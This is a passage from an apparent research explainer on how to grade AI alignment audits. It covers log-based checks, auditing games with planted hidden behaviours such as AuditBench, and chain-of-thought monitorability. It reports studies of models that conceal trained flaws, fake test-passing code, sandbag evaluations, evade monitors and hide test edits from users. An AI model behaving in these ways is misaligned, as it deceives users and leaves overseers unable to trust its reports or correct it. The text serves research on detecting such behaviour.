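| Did the auditor test alternatives? | An obvious other explanation fits the results equally well | No: the target may have been correcting bad tests |
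| Does the report match the log? | The report describes something that never happened or omits a result that matters | No: nobody forbade the target to edit tests |

The log supports the narrower verdict that the target edited contradictory tests in 9 of 20 programs and failed to tell the user in 3.

The question about alternatives is the easiest to overlook, because a check the auditor never ran does not appear in the record. Suppose a target that cheats would edit 50% of the contradictory tests, and an honest target would edit 40% because the tests are wrong. Each edit then favours cheating by only 50 to 40. If the tests were difficult but correct, an honest target might edit 2%, and each edit would favour cheating by 50 to 2. The auditor needed to give the target difficult but correct tests before it said anything about motives.

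A grader should first ask whether the probe could have revealed the behaviour. If it couldn't, a clean result is no evidence that the behaviour is absent, even if the auditor read the result correctly and reported it honestly.

The faults also differ in seriousness. Zhou and colleagues deduct 3 points out of 100 for an error that doesn't weaken what the user asked for, 12 for one that weakens a substantive fact or comparison, and 25 for one that reverses the core conclusion or invalidates necessary evidence. An error of the last kind also caps the score at 60. By that standard, step 5 is a critical error, because the developer asked specifically whether the target hides its edits.

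### Grounded claims and true claims

A claim in a report can lack support in the log and still be true. Zhou and colleagues therefore grade support and truth separately. A language model first checks whether the log supports every substantive part of a claim. Tool results, retrieved text and calculations on numbers in the log count as support, but the agent's own reasoning and plans don't. The model then checks whether the claim is true, using outside sources where necessary, and marks it as verified, refuted or unverified.

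One agent wrote that inflation averaged roughly 3% a year from 1915 to 1970. It had found this in someone's reading notes on an investment book, but the book gives about 2.5%, so the claim was grounded but false. Another agent correctly explained that the cost of capital includes both the interest lenders charge and the return investors demand. It had retrieved nothing on the subject, so this claim was true but ungrounded.

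True but ungrounded claims made up 14.8% of GPT-6 Astra's claims, while only 0.03% were ungrounded and refuted. Across the 18 combinations of model and software tested, between 43% and 91% of ungrounded claims were true. The automated grader's judgements of grounding seem fairly reliable. They matched expert labels on 92% of 2,126 sampled claims, about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

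A true claim from memory is often harmless in finance, and the benchmark deducts nothing for it, but in a safety audit it is a serious fault if the claim is about the target. Suppose the developer in the invented audit had trained the target to keep editing tests even when users forbid it. The auditor's claim that the target does this would be true, and a grader who knew about the training would mark it as verified. But the auditor never tested this, and it might have written the same sentence about a target that stops when told to.

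An auditor that put this sentence in every report would be right only as often as its targets had the flaw. On a real target, the grader usually can't look up the truth elsewhere, because the main evidence about the target comes from tests like the one the auditor skipped. But a grader can check background claims, such as what a software specification requires, without relying on the log, and can treat them much as Zhou and colleagues do.

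The rate of ungrounded claims depends on both the model and its harness, the program that runs the model and gives it tools. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate of true but ungrounded claims ranged from 12% to 47% across harnesses. Two of the highest rates, 62% and 71%, came from products for which the researchers had only partial logs. Those agents may have found evidence missing from the logs, so an audit's grade for grounding means little unless the log is complete.

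### Reports with checkable citations

Checking whether a claim is grounded can require searching through a very long log. A structured evidence report shortens the search by requiring the auditor to attach numbered evidence to each finding. The auditor would cite the output of the script in step 4 and quote the count to support the claim about 9 edited programs, but it would have nothing relevant to cite for the claim about users forbidding edits.

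*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) studied reports that cite their evidence, in audits of policy texts rather than AI models. A small language model read 60 passages from laws and other AI governance documents, and had to cite numbered evidence entries and the exact text in each passage that supported its findings. Software checked that every cited entry existed, and human reviewers then judged whether the evidence supported the findings.

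Reviewers were needed because the number of citations did not show how well a report tied its claims to the text. Reports given notes on the passage as evidence cited an average of 3.9 entries and scored 4.5 out of 5 on this measure. When Yoo replaced the notes with summaries of a language model's internal activity, citations rose to 10.1 per report, but the score fell to 3.3. With both kinds of evidence, the score returned to 4.5. A report can also be mostly right while relying on irrelevant evidence. When Yoo swapped in internal evidence from a different case, 39 of the 60 reports were still largely correct but badly misused that evidence.

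Audits of models may produce different rates, and a stronger auditor might cite more carefully. But a program can confirm only that a citation exists and that the quotation is accurate, so someone still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

### From a general question to explicit criteria

Two graders may disagree on the answer to a rubric question such as "Does the inference follow?" Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for turning such questions into reliable labels.

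1. **Decide what the labels are for.** If the aim is to find rare, serious faults, such as invented test runs, a missed case is worse than a false alarm, because a human can check each flag. If the aim is to estimate how common a fault is, both kinds of error matter.
2. **Confirm that the log contains what the grader needs.** This includes the instructions and, for some questions, the final outcome.
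3. **Write a rubric and validate it against human labels.** The evaluator starts with a general question, reads example logs and narrows the question into necessary and sufficient conditions. People then label a balanced sample of other logs, held out from the work on the rubric, and the evaluator compares their labels with the grader's.
4. **Measure how the labels relate to outcomes.** The evaluator first compares how often the fault occurs in successes and failures, and makes no causal claims without an experiment.

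Kirgis and colleagues started with the general question of whether users could talk a customer-service agent out of company policy, then narrowed it. Their final rubric requires a clear policy against what the user wants, an attempt by the user to get it anyway, and an action by the agent that breaks the policy to satisfy the user. An agent that breaks the policy without any pressure doesn't count. An audit rubric might narrow "Did the auditor misrepresent its results?" in the same way, by requiring that the report state a number, quotation or test run, that the log contradict it or have no record of it, and that the auditor not correct it.

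Their figures also show why validation matters. Using a five-step rubric, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 airline tasks that the researchers had found faulty by hand, but also 12 of the 25 sound ones, for a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 96% and 64%. If 5% of a set of logs contained a fault, a grader with GPT-5's error rates would flag about half of the set. The researchers had also used some of the same tasks to develop the rubric, so results on held-out tasks could be worse.

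The last principle needs outcome labels, which in practice come from audits with planted behaviours. Suppose 30 of 40 such audits reach the right verdict, and a grader finds a misread result in 10 of those 30 and in 6 of the other 10. Audits with a misread result are then right 62.5% of the time (10 of 16) and audits without one 83% of the time (20 of 24), a ratio of 0.75. The misreadings may have caused some of the wrong verdicts, but auditors may also misread more results on difficult targets, where they would do worse anyway.

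### What written reasoning can leave out

Some of the rubric's questions rely on the auditor's written reasoning, which may not show what led to the verdict. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. An auditor might reach its verdict because it saw a file called "test-editing model", then write a sound argument from the test results. The small maths model that Mang and colleagues studied in 2025 often had the correct answer among its likely guesses before it wrote any reasoning, so it may sometimes have effectively settled on its answer first.

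A related property, monitorability, is how well an overseer can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning, or chain of thought. According to Gizmodo, a mid-2025 paper whose co-authors included several OpenAI researchers called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability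 across most output lengths.

This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring for audits, because although planning a whole investigation takes a lot of reasoning, ignoring one worrying reply takes very little. OpenAI concluded that auditing techniques have to go beyond the chain of thought.

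Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. They worried that other companies would extend the technique until humans could not follow a model's reasoning at all, and this concerned them more than Astra itself.

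A grader can judge an argument without knowing whether it was the auditor's real reason. If the recorded results support the conclusion, the inference is sound. But a careful-looking argument and a chain of thought that never mentions cheating are both weak evidence that the auditor is honest.

### What recorded actions can settle

If the software running the audit keeps the log and the auditor can't alter it, a grader can use the recorded actions to check, without trusting the auditor, which probes ran, what the target replied and whether the report's counts and quotations are accurate. In the invented audit, these records are enough for a grader to find the miscount, the six disclosed edits and the missing test with users who forbade edits.

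Graders need judgement to decide whether an inference follows and which alternatives the auditor should have tested. The log contains the relevant results, but two competent graders may still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

When a probe finds nothing, the log alone often can't show whether the probe could have found the behaviour. Checking this requires trying the probe on a target known to have the behaviour. The log also can't guarantee that a tool's output was correct, so a faulty tool can lead to a claim that is fully grounded in the log but false.

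The auditor's motives are the hardest part to check, because an auditor that notices a worrying reply and decides not to pursue it can leave the same recorded actions as one that never noticed it.

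## What do audits with a planted answer reveal about each stage?

In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a target model, and an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is tries to find it. Because the first team knows the flaw, it can mark the auditor's verdict right or wrong, which provides the outcome label that ordinary audits lack. It can also read the log of a failed audit and work out where the audit went wrong.

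### From human teams to AI auditors

Marks and colleagues proposed the method in a 2025 paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training was scored and to conceal this goal. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the goal.

In a later game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), human auditors tried to identify models that underperform on purpose. The game had ten models and one team of auditors, which the researchers considered too few for quantitative guarantees. Several techniques looked promising afterwards, but the researchers knew by then which models were underperforming, so they did not consider this strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game. They also thought that AI auditors might one day provide quantitative results, but that humans were still better at detection.

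Anthropic had already replaced the human teams with AI auditors in July 2025, with a different game for each of its three agents.

| Agent | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal in the model from Marks and colleagues' game | Won 13% of single runs, and 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test that separates models with a given behaviour from models without it | Succeeded in 88% of runs |
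| Red-teaming agent | Find behaviours that nobody has described to it | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The evaluation agent starts with a description of the behaviour, whereas the investigator has to come up with its own hypothesis. That probably explains part of the difference between 88% and 13%, although the two agents also faced different targets.

### Early fixation

Anthropic found that the investigator tended to fixate on its first hypotheses. The target had 53 separate biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and the investigator had to find their common cause (Boyer, 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reading-group notes on Anthropic's full report).

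Suppose an auditor notices the chocolate first. It asks for a cake, a soup and a salad, finds chocolate in all three, and keeps asking for recipes until its time runs out. It reads every result correctly and correctly concludes that the target overuses chocolate, but it chooses its tests poorly. A fourth recipe reveals almost nothing about why the target does this, and a question about medicine or travel would have been more useful. A grader that judges each step separately could pass all of them, so it also has to look at a whole phase of the audit and check which other hypotheses the auditor could have tested.

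Running many investigators in parallel helps because they can fixate on different things. According to Boyer's notes, the agent that combined their findings started with ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had a 13% chance of containing the right answer, at least one of the ten would contain it about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The combined system won only 42% of the time. So if the notes are accurate and the ten reports came from comparable runs, the combining agent often received the right answer but failed to pick it.

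### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

A game with one target can't show whether an auditor is good at auditing in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditors on 56 target models. They planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and then trained the models to conceal it in two ways, which gives four models for each behaviour.

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the context. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. A third model responds to impossible programming problems with code that only reproduces the expected test results, and presents it as a complete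 solution.

In the first planting method, the researchers trained the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The model then showed the behaviour when told that it was PRISM-4.

In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on conversations confessed to the planted behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51%. To reduce these confessions, the researchers collected conversations that contained them and had a language model rewrite the replies to remove them. One concealment method trains the target to imitate the rewritten replies. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also trains it away from the original confessions. After KTO, the confession rates fell to about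 1% and 2% respectively.

### What the auditors found

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then narrowed its findings to at most ten candidate behaviours. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counted the audit as a success if any candidate captured the planted behaviour. The researchers tested 13 tool configurations and ran each 16 times on every target, for 11,648 audits in total.

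In the default configuration, the auditor could only chat with the target and set its instructions. Each of the other 12 added one tool:

- **Sampling tools.** With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target's reply. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message. With text completion, the target continues a piece of plain text.
- **Batch versions of the three sampling tools.** A second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the target's responses at once. The researchers call these tools "scaffolded".
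- **Petri.** The auditor gets summaries of 50 conversations in which Petri had already probed the target.
- **Five interpretability tools.** Two of them steer the target by altering its internal activity, for example towards honesty. The other three translate that activity into readable features, words or descriptions.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Share of audits won |
| --- | --- |
| None (default) | 35.5% |
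| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Batch user sampling | 53.2% |
| Batch text completion | 58.0% |

These figures come from the current version of the paper, after the researchers corrected some faulty targets and re-ran every experiment. In the March post, the figures were about 37% for the default auditor and over 50% for the best tools.

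The auditor's success varied widely between targets. With batch text completion, it won 86.6% and 82.6% of its audits on the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall figure of 58.0% implies that it won only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The hardest targets were those trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. All four groups had the same behaviours, so how easy a flaw is to find depends heavily on how the researchers planted and concealed it.

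### Where the evidence gets lost

Some tools revealed the planted behaviour when tested alone but didn't help the auditor find it, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure the tools separately, they ran each one on fixed prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been told the planted behaviour, then judged whether each output would point an uninformed auditor towards it. Comparing these tests with the full audits amounts to grading the audit in stages.

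The first stage of an audit is surfacing evidence with a tool. The model that favours Anthropic staff behaves normally with everyone else, so ordinary chat rarely exposes the favouritism. When the auditor used batch user sampling, the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then found the favouritism by comparing how the target treated users from different AI companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations, both without KTO.

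Prompting sometimes reveals nothing useful. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five small models with hidden behaviours and five matching models without them, then tried ten prompting attacks on every model, collecting 100 responses per attack. The flawed models and their clean counterparts showed the behaviour at indistinguishable rates, so an auditor restricted to these attacks could have failed without making a mistake.

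Kane and colleagues could distinguish models that had the behaviour from those that did not by training a small share of each model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of it. The models that already had the behaviour learned faster and came to show it more widely. The method tests a hypothesis the auditor already has, because someone must first choose which behaviour to train on. They have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

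At the second stage, the auditor has to use the tool enough. In AuditBench, auditors with access to text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of their runs. Auditors with the ordinary version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained behaviours that the batch version reliably surfaced. Auditors also used prefilling badly, often starting the target's reply with words it would probably have written anyway.

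At the third stage, the auditor has to tell useful evidence from noise. Petri's summaries helped it find the model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 by default). But they made it worse at finding the model that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60 by default). Auditors that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as default auditors. Half of them used those probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which default auditors almost never raised. Steering the target towards honesty was also misleading, because it often admitted to faults it didn't have.

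Finally, the auditor has to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, one interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to the flaw, but the auditors asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes much more cheerful as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but auditors mistook it for sycophancy.

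### Which stage is worth repairing?

Suppose a tool surfaces the evidence in 90% of audits. When it does, the auditor uses the tool enough and recognises the evidence 50% of the time. When the auditor recognises the evidence, it forms the right hypothesis 80% of the time. The auditor then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 36% of its audits.

| Stage made perfect | Calculation | Share of audits won |
| --- | --- | --- |
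| None | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 36% |
| Surfacing the evidence | 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 40% |
| Using the tool and recognising the evidence | 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.8 | 72% |
| Forming the hypothesis | 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.0 | 45% |

Improving the middle stage would help most. Raising it from 50% to 60% would increase the total from 36% to 43%, which is more than a perfect tool would achieve. A developer who looked only at the total might have spent months improving the tool instead.

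The batch tools are a real example of such a repair. They sample in the same way as the ordinary versions, but they generate many varied prompts automatically instead of relying on the auditor to write them. For text completion, this raised the win rate from about 35% to 58%. Some of the gain may come from better prompts as well as more of them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that tool design may matter less as auditors become more capable.

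In the multiplication formula, a tool can at worst contribute nothing, but in AuditBench, steering towards honesty reduced the win rate by 13 points. An auditor has limited time, and a misleading tool takes time away from questions that would have worked. A fuller account would also record what the auditor did less of when it had the tool.

The rates also have to come from the same audits. AuditBench's separate tool tests used fixed prompts, which may differ from those an auditor would choose, so multiplying their results by the auditor's own success rates could give the wrong answer. A better method would be to read the logs of failed audits and mark the first stage at which each lost the evidence. Someone who knows the planted behaviour can do this fairly easily, because they know what a missed clue pointed to.

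### Wins reached by poor steps

Neither the AuditBench paper nor Anthropic's summary of its three agents reports how many wins depended on faulty steps. Boyer's notes come closest to reporting such a win. In the red-teaming agent's game, the researchers put the planted behaviours in the targets' system instructions, the text a model receives before each conversation. The agent sometimes used those instructions to uncover the behaviour. Boyer doesn't explain how, or say how many of the seven successes this affected. Such a win is poor evidence about audits of real models, because a flaw that arises in training isn't written in a model's instructions. AuditBench avoids this problem by training the behaviours into the models.

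The notes also list faults in the evaluation agent's test designs, such as samples that were too small, unrealistic prompts and too many metrics. The agent succeeded in 88% of runs overall, so some successful runs may well have used faulty designs, but the notes don't connect the faults to results.

AuditBench's logs would be a good place to look for audits that won despite faulty steps. The auditor is instructed to keep several hypotheses active, vary one thing at a time and compare each result with a neutral baseline. For every candidate behaviour, it must write a file with the suspected trigger, exact quotations from the target, similar prompts that did not trigger the behaviour, and any remaining uncertainty. But the model that decides whether the audit won is instructed to judge only whether a candidate matches the planted behaviour, so an auditor that invented all its comparisons would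 still win if it named the right behaviour.

A step grader could check these files against the logs and count how many wins had sound evidence behind them. Researchers can test the step grader itself by planting faults in logs as well as in targets.

### How much a win proves

A win in AuditBench means that at least one of up to ten candidates was right. If every audit listed ten candidates and every win contained one match, about 3.6% of the default auditor's candidates would describe the planted behaviour. Some of the others might describe real flaws that the original Llama model already had, but a developer would have to check them all.

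The auditor is also told in its instructions that the target has a planted behaviour, which is true of all 56 targets. AuditBench therefore measures sensitivity but not specificity, because it has no clean targets on which the auditor could raise a false alarm. Other tests include clean targets, such as the blind test of sabotaging models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026).

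The judge model's mistakes matter most when wins are rare. Suppose auditors find the planted behaviour in 20% of audits, and the judge accepts every correct list and 5% of the incorrect ones. The reported win rate would be 24%, and one win in six would be false. AuditBench also relies on Claude models at nearly every stage. They helped write the training data, carried out the audits and judged the results, and they could share blind spots.

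Developing an auditing tool on the models used to test it can also inflate results. Anthropic used the game from Marks and colleagues both to improve its investigator and to test it, and acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative despite precautions against overfitting. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the published results. One of their showcase examples uses one of the 12, a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. An interpretability tool raised the number of wins on this model from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but the researchers had also used the model when tuning the tool's settings.

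The target may also have flaws other than the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 audit logs from their original experiments for behaviours that they had not planted. In about 20% of the logs, the target did not stop at the end of its reply and also wrote the user's next message. A mistake in the KTO training data caused this, and the researchers fixed it and retrained the models. An auditor that reported this flaw in the original experiments would have received no credit for it. The win rates did not reveal the flaw, and the researchers found it only by checking the logs.

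A planted behaviour can also be too weak for a fair test. All 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. But before Kane and colleagues used AuditBench's smaller models, based on Qwen3-14B, they removed those that did not show the behaviour clearly enough, which left seven.

Success at finding planted flaws may not predict success at finding natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think their targets may be easier to audit than models with natural flaws, because the narrow training that plants a flaw changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity. Flaws that develop throughout training may be more diffuse. AuditBench's four groups also differ so much that it is risky to apply a win rate from one kind of target to another.

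One way to reduce this problem is to use natural flaws that have already been found. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model whose responses sometimes include false claims of having run code when it has no means of running any. Their test prompts did not trigger this behaviour, but other researchers had found prompts that do through a large automated search. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of the behaviour, the model reached 64% of its score with full training. For angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs, which the search had not found, the figure was 0%. Such cases provide outcome labels for flaws that nobody planted, but the labels for the other two behaviours are less certain because they rest on the search's failure to find them.

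## Which checks work without knowing the right verdict?

When an auditor investigates a real model, there is no planted answer to compare the verdict with. A grader can still check the auditor's statements against the log. Researchers can also change the evidence to see whether the report changes with it, or plant errors in a log to measure how many a step grader catches.

### Replaying and recomputing

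In the invented audit of the coding assistant, the auditor gave the target 20 programs with contradictory tests. The target edited the tests in 9 of them and told the user about 6 of those edits. A program could check the auditor's report in four ways:

- **Replay a tool call.** It runs the file-comparison script again on the saved files, which should again find edits in 9 programs.
- **Recompute a number.** It works out the reported total from the separate results for each program.
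- **Find a quotation.** It searches the log for the exact words that the report attributes to the target.
- **Abstain.** It returns "inconclusive" when the log doesn't contain what a claim needs. The auditor claimed that the target kept editing tests when users forbade it, but no user did, so the log can neither confirm nor refute this.

These checks take few resources and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the target, but they inherit errors from the tools. A script that compares only file sizes will miss any edit that leaves the size unchanged, and replaying the script will miss the edit again. An accurate quotation can also mislead if the target took the statement back in its next sentence.

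Replay can't reproduce the target's replies either, because models generate text partly at random. Running a conversation again produces new evidence but doesn't confirm what happened the first time. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *CLAIMRECEIPT*, therefore built a program that replays only what came after a model's recorded output, and used it to verify claims about a simulated hotel market. In all 600 transactions with scripted sellers, the program correctly reproduced everything from the seller's offer to the profit. In all 792 others, most of which involved language models, it started from the recorded offer and correctly reproduced the buyer's choice and the profit.

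Correct numbers can support a false conclusion. In one experiment in this market, a guardrail on the agents seemed to work, but the runs with and without it used different offer formats, so the format might have caused the difference. The program caught this by comparing the recorded settings of the two groups. In a later experiment with matching formats, the guardrail's estimated effect was +37.6 (95% interval −34.2 to 109.3), and the program returned "inconclusive".

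The program agreed with all five verdicts from Zhu and Chang's earlier manual audit of the same data. They warn that this is evidence that the program faithfully automates their audit, not evidence of independent accuracy. Five verdicts are also very few, and a rule that ignored the data and gave one fixed answer for each criterion would have matched four of them.

The program also gave the expected answer on 11 planted faults, such as selective reporting and repeated runs counted as independent data, and it raised no alarm on eight harmless changes. But the researchers designed those faults themselves, so the result mainly shows that the program follows its specification. The specification may not be clear to others, since a language model given the written rules correctly predicted the program's answers on three of the 11 faults. The researchers treat that result as exploratory because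 they changed the procedure after a first attempt failed.

### What the log has to contain

According to Zhu and Chang, a record is sufficient to check a claim exactly when, for any two runs that would leave the same record, the claim is true of both or false of both. Suppose the coding-assistant audit had saved the edited files but not the target's closing messages. A target that disclosed every edit and a target that disclosed none could then leave the same record, so no grader, however capable, could use it to check a claim that the target kept its edits secret.

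Ordinary logs can fail this condition. The researchers considered 12 kinds of claim about the hotel market. Final scores, transcripts and conventional signed logs were each insufficient for every one, because they left out information such as the buyer's private valuation or the experiment's settings. The full record was sufficient for all 12, but only because the researchers had designed it for those claims.

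Good records of individual runs also don't reveal whether a run is missing. To detect that, someone has to commit to a list of runs in advance. Zhu and Chang signed and timestamped a list of 30 transactions before any of them took place. When they withheld the final record of one, the program returned "inconclusive" for the completeness of the data, although the other 29 records were intact. The record-keeping added 0.021% to the models' running time.

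An auditor could likewise commit to a list of 20 conversations before it starts. If it then dropped five that contradicted its hypothesis, the gap would be visible. But an operator could run unlisted trials first and list only the kinds of conversation that turned out well. In the hotel experiment, a single operator also held all the signing keys, so the signatures offered little protection if that operator was dishonest.

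### Swapping the evidence

Mechanical checks can confirm that a cited result exists, but not that the auditor relied on it. A researcher can test this by changing the result and having the auditor write its report again. In the coding-assistant audit, the researcher could rewrite the closing messages so that the target discloses all 9 edits. If the auditor still reports secret editing, its conclusion doesn't depend on the messages. The researcher doesn't need to know how the real target behaves, only that the two sets of messages should lead to different reports. Because an auditor's output is partly random, the researcher should collect several reports for each version of the messages.

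Yoo ran a test of this kind on the auditor of policy texts, giving it summaries of internal activity from the wrong case. The auditor wasn't told about the swap and cited 9.7 evidence entries per report, almost as many as with the right summaries. Of the 39 reports that were still largely correct but misused the irrelevant evidence, only 3 included a warning that some of the evidence was weak.

The swap changed some of the reports' conclusions and lowered their average correctness score from 4.6 to 3.6 out of 5. For example, one passage from the EU AI Act exempted some systems from the high-risk category unless they profile people. With summaries from another case, the auditor missed part of the profiling rule. The auditor cited the irrelevant evidence about as readily as it would have cited relevant evidence.

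Policy reports are probably an easy test, because the auditor could always rely on the passage itself. An auditor that investigates a model has no such passage, so bad evidence could distort its verdict more. But a stronger auditor than the small model in this study might notice the mismatch.

A report can correctly stay the same when the evidence changes. For example, an auditor with three independent reasons for a verdict should keep the verdict after losing one of them. If the report does change, this shows only that the evidence had some influence, since the auditor may have misread both versions of the evidence.

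### Changing what the auditor knows

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) varied the auditor's background material instead. The study gave Petri's auditor 60 turns to get a coding agent to misbehave. The auditor received no extra material in one condition and an open-source codebase for inspiration in another. In a third, it received transcripts of the agent on a related benchmark, along with the benchmark's abstract. Three judge models then scored the agent's behaviour from 1 to 10.

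The table gives the average scores for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. Each average comes from 20 audits, except one, which comes from 18.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts and abstract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
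| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 for cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's first set of audits and 6.1 when the same auditor worked with different background material. Both scores can be accurate for the situations that the auditor set up, but comparing them is enough to show, without any outcome label, that the low score is a poor basis for concluding that Grok 4.5 hardly ever cheats.

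The transcripts themselves seem to have contributed little. Supplying only the abstract produced most of the same increase, perhaps because the abstract describes the kind of task that provokes cheating. The increase disappeared with differently worded instructions for the same behaviour, whereas a library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. Neither kind of material consistently affected sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions.

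The main gap in this evidence is that Slater and colleagues scored the target's behavior but not the auditor's probes. The higher scores could come from better probes, or from scenarios so contrived that cheating was almost the expected solution. The codebase could have made the auditor less inventive, or made the scenarios realistic enough that the target behaved better. Separating these explanations would require grading the probes directly, for example by counting how many audits included a task that the target could complete only by cheating.

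### Changing the target's situation

Researchers can also test an auditor's explanation of why a target misbehaved. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) audited Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated settings that give an AI agent an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, often because they were overeager in playing a role or pursuing a goal. In Gram's investigator pipeline, an AI agent runs targeted experiments to find out what drives the misbehaviour. More realistic settings and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero.

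A pipeline like this could test a causal claim in an audit report. Suppose an auditor writes that the target disabled a safety check because it was under time pressure. The investigator would remove the deadline, change nothing else and run the scenario many times. If the target originally disabled the check in 2.5% of runs, then 100 runs would contain no cases about 8% of the time even if the deadline made no difference (0.975¹⁰⁰). So 100 runs without a case would be only modest evidence for the auditor's explanation, and several hundred would be much stronger evidence.

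Such experiments can't identify a cause that the investigator never thinks to vary. Gram's sabotage rates may have dropped because the models behave well in realistic work, or because the changes removed pressures that some real tasks contain.

### Planting faults in a log

A planted fault is a known error that someone inserts into a log or report to see whether a step grader finds it. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, planted faults in automated machine learning, where an AI agent prepares the data and then chooses and trains a model. They made 75 of 125 decisions faulty, for example by letting test data influence the preparation of the training data. Their grader caught 68 of the 75 faults (91% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 50 sound decisions (90% specificity).

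These figures provide very little evidence about how well language models grade. The paper describes a language-model judge, but the version that produced the results used fixed rules with random noise added to the scores. Each type of planted fault produced a characteristic pattern in those scores, and the grader looked for those patterns. Most of the seven faults it missed had descriptions with no obvious warning sign. The share of faulty decisions was also unusually high. If only 5% of decisions had been faulty, about two thirds of the flags from a grader with the same error rates would have been false alarms.

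Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested actual language models in *DiscoveryAgent*. DiscoveryAgent is a system of AI agents that carries out scientific research and saves the results and code of every query. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and falsified 25 of them, for instance by changing numbers, exaggerating effects or deleting caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of falsified claims.

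GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 with access to the log and 0.268 with the report alone. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667, so the model must have missed most of the falsified claims when it didn't have the log.

How a log is organised also matters. In one test with the log of a simpler coding agent, the falsified report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three graders missed the omission. The evidence was in the log, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

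The researchers also tested whether a grader of this kind helps people find errors. They drew up 75 possible errors for a paper on protein research, removed the easy ones, the duplicates and the nearly impossible ones, and planted the remaining 36. Eight reviewers then had an hour each to search. All eight had the paper and the code, and four also had the full log and an AI grader they could question about it.

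| | Paper and code | Paper, code, log and AI grader |
| --- | --- | --- |
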